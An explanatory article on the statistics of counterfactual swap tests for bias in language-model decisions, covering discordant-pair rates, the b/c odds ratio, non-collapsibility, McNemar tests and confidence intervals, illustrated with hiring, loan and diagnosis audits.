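# Odds ratios and discordant-pair rates as measures of counterfactual bias in paired model predictions

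## What does a counterfactual swap test record?

A counterfactual swap test checks a decision-making model for bias by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed, usually one that indicates the person's identity, such as a name, pronoun or honorific. If the two decisions differ, the changed detail is the likely cause. The auditor records how often the decisions differ and which version gets the more favourable one. Researchers have run such tests on language models that screen job applicants, assess loan applications, admit students and summarise care records.

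In a counterfactual swap test of hiring, an auditor writes a candidate profile under a distinctively White name and asks a model whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. In a separate conversation, the auditor submits the same profile for the same job under a distinctively Black name. The change of name is the counterfactual swap, and the two decisions on the profile form a pair, one under version A of the input and one under version B. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen language models with 6,006 real US job postings. They made four pairs of applications for each posting, or 24,024 pairs per model, and told the models to answer only yes or no.

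The design comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications and count the callbacks. Gao and colleagues summarise the best-known of these experiments, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones in Boston and Chicago. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably be suspicious, so field experiments mostly compare averages over different applications. An auditor testing a model that keeps no memory between conversations can submit the same case under both names and record both decisions.

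### Where the test comes from

The statistics for comparing paired results are much older than the models. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging whether two correlated proportions, meaning proportions from the same or matched subjects, differ significantly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children whose doctors checked them for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Two children had the condition before and eight had it after. Seven children acquired it and one lost it. The other thirteen did not change, since one had it both times and twelve never had it. The McNemar test compares the seven with the one and ignores the thirteen.

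The word "counterfactual" comes from a different line of work. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This definition is demanding because it relies on a causal model, so an analyst who changes a person's race on paper must also change whatever race caused. In one of their examples, members of a racial group are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to crash. An insurer that charges more for red cars then treats them unfairly without using race as an input.

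Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to text in a much narrower form, replacing identity words and leaving everything else unchanged. A toxicity classifier (software that flags abusive comments) rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Garg and colleagues stated that they changed words in a text and not anyone's actual identity, and the same limit applies to a name swap on a résumé.

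Even a swap that changes only gendered words takes some care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) compared summaries of male and female versions of care notes from a London local authority, with "Mrs Smith" changed to "Mr Smith" throughout. Rickman first dropped notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would have made them describe a different situation. After this and other checks, 617 pairs remained.

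### The paired table

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to a screening model, each once under name A and once under name B. Each pair of results falls into one of four cells.

| | Version B favourable | Version B unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A favourable** | 420 | b = 18 | 438 |
| **Version A unfavourable** | c = 6 | 556 | 562 |
| **Total** | 426 | 574 | 1,000 |

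The model accepts 420 applications under both names and rejects 556 under both. Statisticians call these 976 pairs concordant and the remaining 24 discordant. The discordant counts are conventionally labelled b and c, as in San José State University's teaching page *Binary Outcome, Matched-Pairs*. Here b counts the pairs with a favourable decision under version A only, and c those with a favourable decision under version B only. The auditor chooses which name is version A and has to state that choice. Gao and colleagues let b stand for "White yes, Black no"; exchanging the labels would have turned every minus sign in their results into a plus.

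Five numbers come out of the table.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant-pair rate | (b + c)/n | 24/1,000 = 2.4% | How often do the two versions get different decisions? |
| Directional rate for A | b/n | 18/1,000 = 1.8% | In what share of cases does only version A succeed? |
| Directional rate for B | c/n | 6/1,000 = 0.6% | In what share of cases does only version B succeed? |
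| Net difference | (b − c)/n | 12/1,000 = 1.2 percentage points | How much higher is the overall approval rate under version A? |
| Discordant-pair odds ratio | b/c | 18/6 = 3.0 | When the decisions differ, how many times as often does version A win? |

Many papers call the discordant-pair rate the flip rate. The ratio b/c is an odds ratio because it estimates how much the swap multiplies the odds of a favourable decision within a single case.

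The discordant-pair rate and the net difference differ only in whether changes in opposite directions cancel. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested whether stereotypes in a passage cause language models to misreport what the passage says, and scored each pair +1, −1 or 0. In the hiring example, a pair scores +1 if only version A succeeds, −1 if only version B does, and 0 if the decisions agree. The net difference is the average score over all pairs, (18 − 6)/1,000. The discordant-pair rate is the same average with the minus signs removed from the scores, (18 + 6)/1,000.

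The two traditions behind the test treat discordant pairs differently. Garg and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually fair only if every swap on every example changes its output by no more than a set tolerance. With yes/no decisions and any tolerance below a full yes-to-no change, a single discordant pair breaks this rule, and the running example has 24. The McNemar test is far more permissive because it tests only whether b and c differ, not how large they are. A model with b = 100 and c = 100 would pass it while deciding a fifth of all cases differently under the two names.

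### What the approval rates leave out

An auditor who reports only overall approval rates gives 43.8% for version A and 42.6% for version B. Both rates include the 420 applications accepted under both names, which cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is b − c = 12, which many different tables share. With these same approval rates, b could be 12 and c zero, so that 12 decisions change. Or b could be 438 and c 426, so that 864 decisions change and no application is accepted under both names. The running example, with 24 changed decisions, is near the low end of that range.

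This happens with real models too. The counts that Gao and colleagues publish contain two pairs of models whose racial gaps are identical to the last application:

| Model | b (White yes, Black no) | c (Black yes, White no) | Net difference (points) | Discordant-pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 3.7% |
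| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each favoured Black-coded names by a net 249 applications, but DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 884 more decisions than Qwen3.5-397B when the names were swapped. GPT-oss-120b's gap is too small to distinguish from zero, so by that measure it is among the fairest models in the audit. However, it accepted only about 13% of applications, or roughly 3,100 under each set of names, and 1,382 applications succeeded only under the White-coded name. Those are more than four in ten of all the White-coded acceptances, and a slightly larger number of applications succeeded only under the Black-coded name. Some of these changes may be noise that would appear even if the same application were submitted twice under the same name, and the table alone is not enough to separate noise from a response to the name.

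When the output is a number, an average can also hide differences in opposite directions. Keita and colleagues had language models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a recruiter, estimated $899 more for the male version on average, although the estimates for a single résumé could differ in either direction. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive adjectives, so the $899 reflects all of these changes together. Salary estimates give the discordant counts b and c only if the researcher first picks a cut-off that turns each estimate into a yes or a no.

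### Percent of what?

In the running example, 18 pairs favour version A, which is 1.8% of all pairs and 75% of the discordant ones. An auditor has to state the denominator each time, because either figure can mislead without it. The sentence "the model preferred name A in 75% of cases" would falsely describe a highly discriminatory system, when this one gave both names the same answer in 97.6% of cases. Reporting only "1.8%" would leave out the three-to-one tilt towards A among the decisions that changed.

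Published audits legitimately report some rates over all inputs and others over only the discordant pairs. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes attributes that might sway a model, edits them into and out of each input, and counts the discordant pairs. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often. The model gave religion as a reason in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. These two figures are not comparable because the first is a share of all applications and the second is a share of only the flipped responses.

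The unit counted can also change. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a model scores two candidates' résumés separately, the scores are compared, and a flip occurs when a change of presentation alters the outcome. A 2.4% flip rate there would mean that 2.4% of comparisons flipped, which is not comparable to a rate of 2.4% of applicants. The paper defines the flip rate as a measure of instability, not error, because a flip may also correct a wrong decision.

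### Two meanings of "bias"

If a flip can be an improvement, counting flips is not the same as counting injustices. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that people use "bias" sometimes as a plain description and sometimes as an accusation, and that this harms the debate. They use the word in its older, neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, whether statistical or moral. Official terminology also leans towards the neutral sense. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, a presentation on the work of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the definition as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups.

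Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in the descriptive sense, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, and treat whether the shift is unfair as a separate question. For example, they found that Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when the applicant wrote in a formal tone. The shift would be calculated the same way for a swap of gender, but far more people would object to a lender that prefers men than to one that prefers formal prose. Garg and colleagues give an example involving sexual orientation, where a toxicity classifier may well be right to treat two phrases differently, because "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not.

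Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard and hold that many such violations are harmless. They consider an asymmetry objectionable when it misrepresents something, treats someone unfairly or departs from an ideal of how a process should run. This distinction fits the paired table well, since b and c measure an asymmetry directly but do not show whether it is objectionable in any of these ways.

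In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that the descriptive sense cannot stand alone. They hold that analysing bias is normative from the start, because it means judging some behaviour good and other behaviour harmful, and they ask researchers to state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Thirty of the papers gave the unfair allocation of resources such as jobs and credit as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. A hiring swap at least measures the outcome people worry about, which is who gets the interview. It still needs the argument that Blodgett and colleagues ask for, which for names on résumés is simply that a name has no bearing on whether someone can do the job. Gao and colleagues apply this argument in both directions, and judge that a screener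 fails equal treatment if it systematically favours either Black-coded or White-coded names.

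## Why is the ratio of the two discordant counts an odds ratio?

The running example's ratio, 18/6 = 3.0, is one count of applications divided by another, but a simple model of how the two decisions arise lets us interpret it as an odds ratio. The ratio's main attraction is that, under this model, the interpretation holds even if the applicants differ enormously in quality.

### Odds and odds ratios

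The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 75% gives odds of 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75%. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. If a model accepts a candidate with 50% probability under name B and 75% under name A, the odds ratio for A relative to B is 3.

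The same odds ratio can go with very different changes in probability:

| Probability under B | Odds under B | Odds under A (three times as high) | Probability under A | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 3/99 | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | 1.07 |

Odds are less intuitive than probabilities, but they have two advantages. Any odds can be tripled and still correspond to a probability below 100%, while a probability of 50% can't be tripled. Switching between acceptances and rejections also just inverts the odds ratio, so an auditor who counts rejections gets 1/3 instead of 3 in every row of the table. Ratios of probabilities lack this symmetry. In the bottom row, acceptance is 1.07 times as probable under A as under B, but rejection is 2.8 times as probable under B as under A.

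### From one application to b/c

Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, so the same application can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Suppose application i has log-odds αᵢ of acceptance under version B (the natural logarithm of the odds), with stronger applications having higher αᵢ. Under version A the log-odds are αᵢ + β, so the swap multiplies each application's odds by e^β. Suppose also that the model draws its two answers independently.

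Multiplying the probability of a yes under one version by the probability of a no under the other gives:

- P(only A succeeds) = e^(αᵢ+β) / [(1 + e^(αᵢ+β)) × (1 + e^αᵢ)]
- P(only B succeeds) = e^αᵢ / [(1 + e^(αᵢ+β)) × (1 + e^αᵢ)]

The denominators are identical, so dividing the top line by the bottom one gives e^(αᵢ+β)/e^αᵢ. The quality of the application, αᵢ, cancels, leaving e^β.

For example, the application in the table with a 50% chance under B produces an A-only result with probability 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5% and a B-only result with probability 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%. For the application with a 1% chance under B, these probabilities are about 2.9% and 0.97%. The borderline application is far more likely to be discordant, but the ratio is 3 for both. Since A-only results are e^β times as probable as B-only results for every application, the same holds for all the applications together, and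 b/c estimates e^β. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives the same proof for pairs of twins, with one twin in the treatment group and one in the control group.

### What if the name matters more for some applicants?

The derivation assumes the same β for every application, which is rarely plausible. A name might matter a lot in applications for sales jobs and not at all in applications for warehouse jobs. When β varies, b/c approaches an average of the individual odds ratios, weighted by each application's probability of a B-only result.

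These weights can pull b/c away from the simple average of the odds ratios. Suppose every application has a 50% chance of acceptance under B, and the odds ratio is 5 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The simple average is 3, but b/c approaches 2, because the applications with the larger odds ratio produce fewer B-only results and so get less weight. If the odds ratio is instead 3 for half of them and 1/3 for the other half, b/c approaches 1, even though the name changes the chance of acceptance for every application. Applications that the model is nearly certain to accept or reject get almost no weight.

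An auditor can check for such differences by splitting the discordant pairs into groups. IARC's *Classical methods of analysis of matched data*, a chapter of Breslow and Day's 1980 textbook for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, does this by age for data on gall-bladder disease and cancer of the womb lining. Each pair had one woman with the cancer and one without. The discordant counts were 13 and 5, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio was 7/1 among women under 70 and 6/4 among older women, but with only 18 discordant pairs, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44). The chapter also notes that b/c equals the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, a standard way of pooling odds ratios from many small tables.

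### What if the two answers are not independent?

The result also depends on the two draws being independent. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of acceptance under A and a 50% chance under B, and the software uses the same random number for both runs, accepting whenever the number is below the applicant's chance. Any number that leads to acceptance under B then also leads to acceptance under A, so B-only results never occur and b/c is infinite, even though the applicant's odds ratio is still 3. Using a separate random draw for each version avoids this problem.

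If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, each application has a probability of exactly 0 or 1 under each name, so its odds are either zero or infinite. The counts b and c still show how many decisions changed in each direction, but b/c no longer estimates a factor that multiplies any application's odds. Auditors often set a model's randomness to zero or close to it, and they should then describe b/c only as a ratio of counts.

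### Why the concordant pairs drop out

The model for the running example has 1,001 unknowns, namely β and a separate αᵢ for each of the 1,000 applications. Statisticians remove the αᵢ by using a conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the data given some feature of the data. Here that feature is the number of acceptances in each pair.

If a pair contains two acceptances or none, that count determines both answers, whatever β is. Such pairs contribute a factor of 1 to the likelihood, so they cannot favour one value of β over another. If a pair contains exactly one acceptance, the acceptance could have come under A or B. By the result above, it came under A with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), which does not depend on αᵢ.

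The 24 discordant pairs therefore behave like 24 tosses of a biased coin, with likelihood

[e^β/(1 + e^β)]^b × [1/(1 + e^β)]^c.

The likelihood is largest when e^β/(1 + e^β) equals the observed share of A-only results, b/(b + c) = 18/24. A share of 75% corresponds to odds of 3, so the estimate of e^β is b/c = 18/6 = 3. The exact confidence intervals for b/c come from the same coin-tossing model. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) credits Andersen with proving in 1970 that such estimates approach the true value as the number of pairs grows, and cites an earlier treatment by Rasch from 1961.

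Because b/c uses only the discordant pairs, it would still be 3.0 if an auditor added a million applications that the model rejects under both names.

### The regression that squares the answer

An auditor might instead fit an ordinary logistic regression to all 2,000 decisions, with one intercept per application and one coefficient for the name. This looks like the same model as above, but it gives an odds ratio of 9.

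Ordinary logistic regression sets each pair's intercept so that the two fitted probabilities add up to the number of acceptances in that pair, which is 1 in a discordant pair. Only version A was accepted in 18 of the 24 discordant pairs, so the fitted probabilities for these pairs are 75% under A and 25% under B. The odds are therefore 3 and 1/3, which gives an odds ratio of 9. In general, the estimate is (b/c)². Collecting more pairs does not correct this estimate, because each new pair adds an intercept that must be estimated from only two decisions.

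IARC's *Conditional logistic regression for matched sets*, a later chapter of the same textbook, reports that the ordinary regression tends to estimate a true ratio of 2 as 4, and a true ratio of 1/2 as 1/4. In the chapter's data on oestrogen use and cancer, the discordant counts of 29 and 3 give a ratio of 9.67, which the ordinary regression would estimate as about 93. The error shrinks as the matched sets grow. With two cases and two controls per set, a true ratio of 2 comes out at about 2.5, and with ten of each the estimate is still about 4% too high. In a swap test, those set sizes correspond to running every application two or ten times under each name. Conditional logistic regression corrects the error. Most statistical packages offer it, and for simple pairs it returns b/c.

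### Why do the approval rates give 1.05?

The marginal odds ratio ignores the pairing and uses only the two overall approval rates. In the running example it is (438/562)/(426/574), or about 1.05. Both 1.05 and 3.0 correctly describe the same 1,000 applications.

For example, suppose that in a pool of 1,000 applications, the model is practically certain to accept 402 and reject 550. The other 48 are borderline, each with a 50% chance of acceptance under name B and a 75% chance under name A. On average, these 48 produce 18 A-only acceptances, 6 B-only acceptances, 18 double acceptances and 6 double rejections. Adding the 402 to the double acceptances and the 550 to the double rejections gives exactly the table in the running example. Name A may well triple the odds of acceptance for all 1,000 applicants, but tripling odds of a million to one for or against acceptance changes almost no decisions,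 so the effect is visible only among the 48.

If all 1,000 applications had been equally strong, each with a 42.6% chance of approval under B, tripling the odds would have raised the approval rate under A to 69%. The marginal odds ratio would then also have been 3, and about 528 pairs would have been discordant instead of 24.

Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) illustrate it in *Making apples from oranges* with an imaginary randomized trial. Patients vary widely in their chance of a good outcome, and the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10. It raises one patient's chance from 4.7% to 33.2%, and a healthier patient's from 88.1% to 98.7%. Yet the odds ratio for the trial as a whole is about 1.6. Because treatment is assigned at random, nothing else differs systematically between the groups, so there is no confounding.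 A swap test has none either, because every application appears once under each name.

This happens because a constant odds ratio other than 1 relates the two probabilities by a curve, not a straight line. With an odds ratio of 3, for example, an applicant with probability x under B has probability 3x/(1 + 2x) under A. When x varies between applicants, their average probability under A differs from the value this formula gives for their average probability under B. Differences in probability do average correctly. The borderline group gains 25 percentage points and everyone else gains almost nothing, so the average gain is 48 × 25/1,000 = 1.2 points, exactly the net difference. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) proves that differences and ratios of probabilities average correctly over groups with suitable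 weights, and that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that non-collapsibility pulls the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, and that a large gap between the overall and within-group ratios requires both a strong effect within groups and large differences in risk between them. Swap tests often have such differences in risk, because screening models accept or reject most applications regardless of the name. Both odds ratios are exactly 1 when b equals c, so the McNemar test works for either. Fagerland and colleagues point out that treating each pair as its own small table and pooling the tables gives a test statistic algebraically identical to McNemar's.

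### Which of the two should an auditor report?

Hanson's *Analysis of matched pairs* uses a survey that asked 1,600 British voters twice, six months apart, whether they approved of the prime minister. Between the surveys, 150 people stopped approving and 86 started. The conditional odds ratio, 86/150 = 0.57, means that a typical individual's odds of approving fell by 43%. The marginal odds ratio, 0.85, describes the whole electorate, whose approval fell from 59% to 55%. It is closer to 1 because many voters firmly liked or disliked the prime minister, so even a large fall in their odds of approving rarely changed their answer.

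The choice in an audit is similar. An auditor who wants to know how strongly a name affects a decision that could go either way needs the ratio of the discordant counts, 3.0. A regulator who wants to know how many people lose interviews needs the approval rates. Their net difference of 1.2 points is much easier to understand for this purpose than an odds ratio of 1.05.

Regression software offers both kinds of ratio, often without making the difference obvious. Mixed-effects logistic regression gives the conditional kind, treating the αᵢ as draws from a bell curve and estimating the curve's centre and width along with β. *Logistic Regression for Matched Case-Control Data*, a message on a mailing list for users of the statistical language R, cites the textbook result that this reproduces the conditional estimate for matched pairs, provided that the two answers in a pair do not tend to disagree.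 In the running example they agree overwhelmingly, so the estimate would again be 3.0. Population-average models, usually fitted with generalised estimating equations, give the marginal kind. They account for the pairing in their standard errors but compare only the overall rates, so they would return 1.05.

When few decisions change, the mixed-effects approach can involve odds so extreme that software has trouble with them. For only 2.4% of pairs to be discordant, the bell curve in the running example would need a standard deviation of about 36 on the log-odds scale. An application one standard deviation above even odds would then have odds of acceptance of more than a thousand trillion to one.

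AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, faced this problem. They showed headlines to four models and had each model rate its simulated emotions, such as anger or confidence, as negative, neutral or positive. In one experiment the swap was a label stating that the headline was confirmed true or false, and in another it was the race, gender or age of a persona the model had to adopt. Labelling false headlines as false made the ratings of three models much more positive but did not remove the differences between personas. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models gave Black personas more negative emotions than White ones.

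For many models and emotions, most headlines got the same rating in every version. The mixed-effects regressions therefore produced extreme variances and unstable, inflated odds ratios, so AlDahoul and colleagues reported population-average ratios instead. That was a sensible choice, but they still had to set aside estimates for which fewer than ten headlines had changed rating. They are only partly right to argue that population-average ratios are directly comparable across models, whereas conditional ratios depend on how much each model's ratings vary between headlines. Population-average ratios depend on that variation too, since a wider spread pulls them closer to 1. Two models with the same shift in odds within each headline can therefore have different population-average ratios.

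### Odds are not likelihood

The most common mistake with odds ratios is in the wording. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short descriptions of imaginary patients, half of them clear cases of anorexia nervosa and half ambiguous. A header varied the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English proficiency and type of area, while the clinical text stayed the same word for word. They asked ten model configurations from five families for one diagnosis per description, and 14 of the 11,520 responses were missing.

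The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases. The header made a large difference in the ambiguous ones, where the models diagnosed major depression in 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients. The regression gave an odds ratio of 6.09, which McCalla and colleagues describe as Black patients being "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis. That cannot be right, because six times 24.8% is about 149%, and Black patients were in fact 2.5 times as likely to receive it.

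| Comparison | Diagnosis | Rates | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio from these rates | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | Depression | 62% and 24.8% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.09 |
| Latine and White | Depression | 71% and 24.8% | 2.9 | 7.4 | 9.57 |
| Asian and White | Anorexia | 46.4% and 25.4% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.88 |
| Low and high income | Depression | 46.1% and 40.4% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.41 |

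A diagnosis that becomes 2.5 times as likely because of a word in the header is already alarming. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities would exaggerate the effect, because the two are close only when the outcome is rare under both versions, as in the 1% row of the earlier table, and these diagnoses were common.

The published odds ratios are also further from 1 than those calculated from the raw rates. The regression holds the model and the patient's other attributes fixed, so its odds ratios are partly conditional, and non-collapsibility moves them further from 1. Confounding does not explain the difference, because the design is balanced. The published values are still not discordant-pair odds ratios, because the regression has an intercept for each model but not for each pair of descriptions. For Black and White patients, the raw rates alone imply only that b/c is at least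 62/24.8 = 2.5, and it could be much higher.

The assumption of a single β fails badly in these data. None of the ten configurations diagnosed depression in a White woman in any of 720 ambiguous cases, but they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Among men, the odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 0.48, so Black men were less likely than White men to receive the diagnosis. The whole excess of diagnoses among Black patients came from women, and the figure of 6.09 describes neither sex.

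## How are confidence intervals and p-values computed?

The running example's odds ratio of 3.0 comes from only 24 discordant pairs. If four of the 18 A-only decisions had been B-only instead, the counts would have been 14 and 10 and the ratio 1.4. Auditors therefore usually report the ratio with a confidence interval, a p-value or both. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. A p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the swap favoured neither version.

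Confidence intervals and p-values both follow from the coin-tossing model, in which b is the number of heads in 24 tosses. If θ is the probability of heads, the odds ratio is θ/(1 − θ), and θ is 1/2 when a swap favours neither version. An auditor can compute any single-proportion interval for 18 heads in 24 tosses and convert both limits into odds. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) points out that the converted interval is exactly as reliable for the odds ratio as the original was for θ.

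### Four intervals for the odds ratio

A Wald interval is an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For b/c, it is computed on the natural log scale, where 3 and 1/3 are equally far from no effect. The standard error of ln(b/c) is approximately √(1/b + 1/c), which is √(1/18 + 1/6) = 0.471 here. The limits are 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.471, or 0.175 and 2.023, and exponentiating them gives an interval for b/c of 1.19 to 7.56.

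The Wilson interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error worked out from that θ and not from the data. Writing m for b + c and z for 1.96, its limits are

[b + z²/2 ± z√(bc/m + z²/4)] / (m + z²).

With 18 and 6 this is (19.92 ± 4.58)/27.84, or 55.1% and 88.0%. As odds, these are 1.23 and 7.33.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower limit is the θ at which 18 or more heads in 24 tosses would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the θ at which 18 or fewer would. Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters b and c + 1, and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of one with parameters b + 1 and c. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks*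 (2026) computes the interval this way and then converts the limits to an odds ratio. The coverage is not exactly 95%. Because b can only be a whole number, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time and usually more often.

The mid-p interval reduces this excess by counting only half the probability of the observed result, 18 heads, when it adds up each tail.

| Method | 95% limits for θ | 95% limits for the odds ratio |
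|---|---|---|
| Wald on the log scale | 54.4% to 88.3% | 1.19 to 7.56 |
| Wilson, converted | 55.1% to 88.0% | 1.23 to 7.33 |
| Mid-p, converted | 55.1% to 89.2% | 1.23 to 8.25 |
| Clopper–Pearson, converted | 53.3% to 90.2% | 1.14 to 9.23 |

All four intervals exclude 1, but they are wide. The data are consistent with the name having almost no effect and with it multiplying the odds sevenfold, which is a good reason not to report 3.0 alone. The choice of method matters far less when there are more discordant pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the hiring audit described earlier, with discordant counts of 985 and 1,234, every method in the table gives an interval of 0.73 to 0.87.

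Statisticians who have compared these methods generally recommend the converted Wilson and mid-p intervals. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to the R package ratesci, also recommends the mid-p interval, or a Wilson interval corrected for skewness so that it misses the true value equally often on each side.

StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs*, a help page for a statistics program, prefers the exact interval. Its example compares two ways of culturing tuberculosis bacteria from 50 specimens. Twelve specimens grew only on medium A and two only on medium B, so the ratio is 6, with an exact interval of 1.34 to 55.2. StatsDirect calls this ratio a relative risk and concludes that the chances of growth are between 1.34 and 55.2 times greater on medium A, which again treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Bacteria grew in 64% of specimens on medium A and 44%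 on medium B, so growth was about 1.5 times as likely on medium A.

### The McNemar test in four forms

The McNemar test compares the observed split of discordant pairs with the even split expected if both directions were equally likely. Its four common forms differ only in how they calculate the p-value.

| Form | Calculation | Running example | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) | 144/24 = 6.0 | 0.014 |
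| Continuity-corrected | χ² = (\|b − c\| − 1)²/(b + c) | 121/24 = 5.04 | 0.025 |
| Exact | Twice the probability of min(b, c) or fewer heads | 2 × 1.13% | 0.023 |
| Mid-p | Exact p-value minus the probability of the observed count | 2.27% − 0.80% | 0.015 |

The asymptotic form approximates the number of heads with a normal distribution. The number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. b exceeds the expected number by (b − c)/2, or (b − c)/√(b + c) standard deviations. Squaring this gives the statistic in the table, which software compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

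The exact p-value comes from counting outcomes. Of the 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of 24 tosses, 190,051 (1.13%) contain six heads or fewer. Doubling this percentage to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 2.27%. Exactly six heads come up in 134,596 sequences (0.80%), and subtracting this percentage from the unrounded exact p-value gives the mid-p value of 1.46%. If b equals c, the exact p-value is 1.

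The continuity correction moves the asymptotic p-value closer to the exact one (0.025 and 0.023). It dates from 1948, when adding up binomial probabilities by hand was laborious. R still applies it by default, so an auditor who runs the standard command unchanged gets the corrected p-value.

### How often each form is wrong

A test at the 5% level should produce a false alarm in 5% of studies where there is no effect. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the actual false alarm rate of each form of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They enumerated every possible table instead of simulating, so their figures contain no random error. They also calculated how many pairs each form needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

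| Form | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Pairs needed to detect a 25-point net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |

The asymptotic test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, even though no theorem guarantees this. The exact and corrected tests stayed so far below 5% that Fagerland and colleagues advise against using either in any situation. They recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept a rate that is often slightly above 5%. The averages make all four tests look somewhat more cautious than they would be in practice, because many scenarios have success rates close to 0 or 100%, where few pairs disagree.

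The choice of test can matter even when there are many pairs. In one example, 161 patients with the blood cancer myeloma had further treatment after a stem cell transplant. Sixteen went into complete remission and six lost it. The asymptotic p-value is 0.033 and the exact one is 0.053, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. They differ this much because the tests use only the 22 pairs in which remission status changed.

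Fagerland and colleagues also evaluated an exact unconditional test, which considers every table that n pairs could have produced, including tables with a different number of discordant pairs. It keeps the guarantee of the exact test and has nearly the same error rates and power as the mid-p test. However, it requires much more computation, and in 2013 only one commercial program offered it.

### The case for the exact test

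Many practitioners still prefer the exact test. StatsDirect recommends basing the analysis on the exact version, which it credits to a 1983 paper by Liddell, and includes McNemar's own test "for interest only". MathWorks' *Liddell*, the description of a MATLAB program for the same test, argues that people usually justify approximations by their speed, and that this justification fails when the exact answer is just as easy to get. That is a good argument against the asymptotic test but a weaker one against mid-p, which uses the same binomial probabilities and takes no longer.

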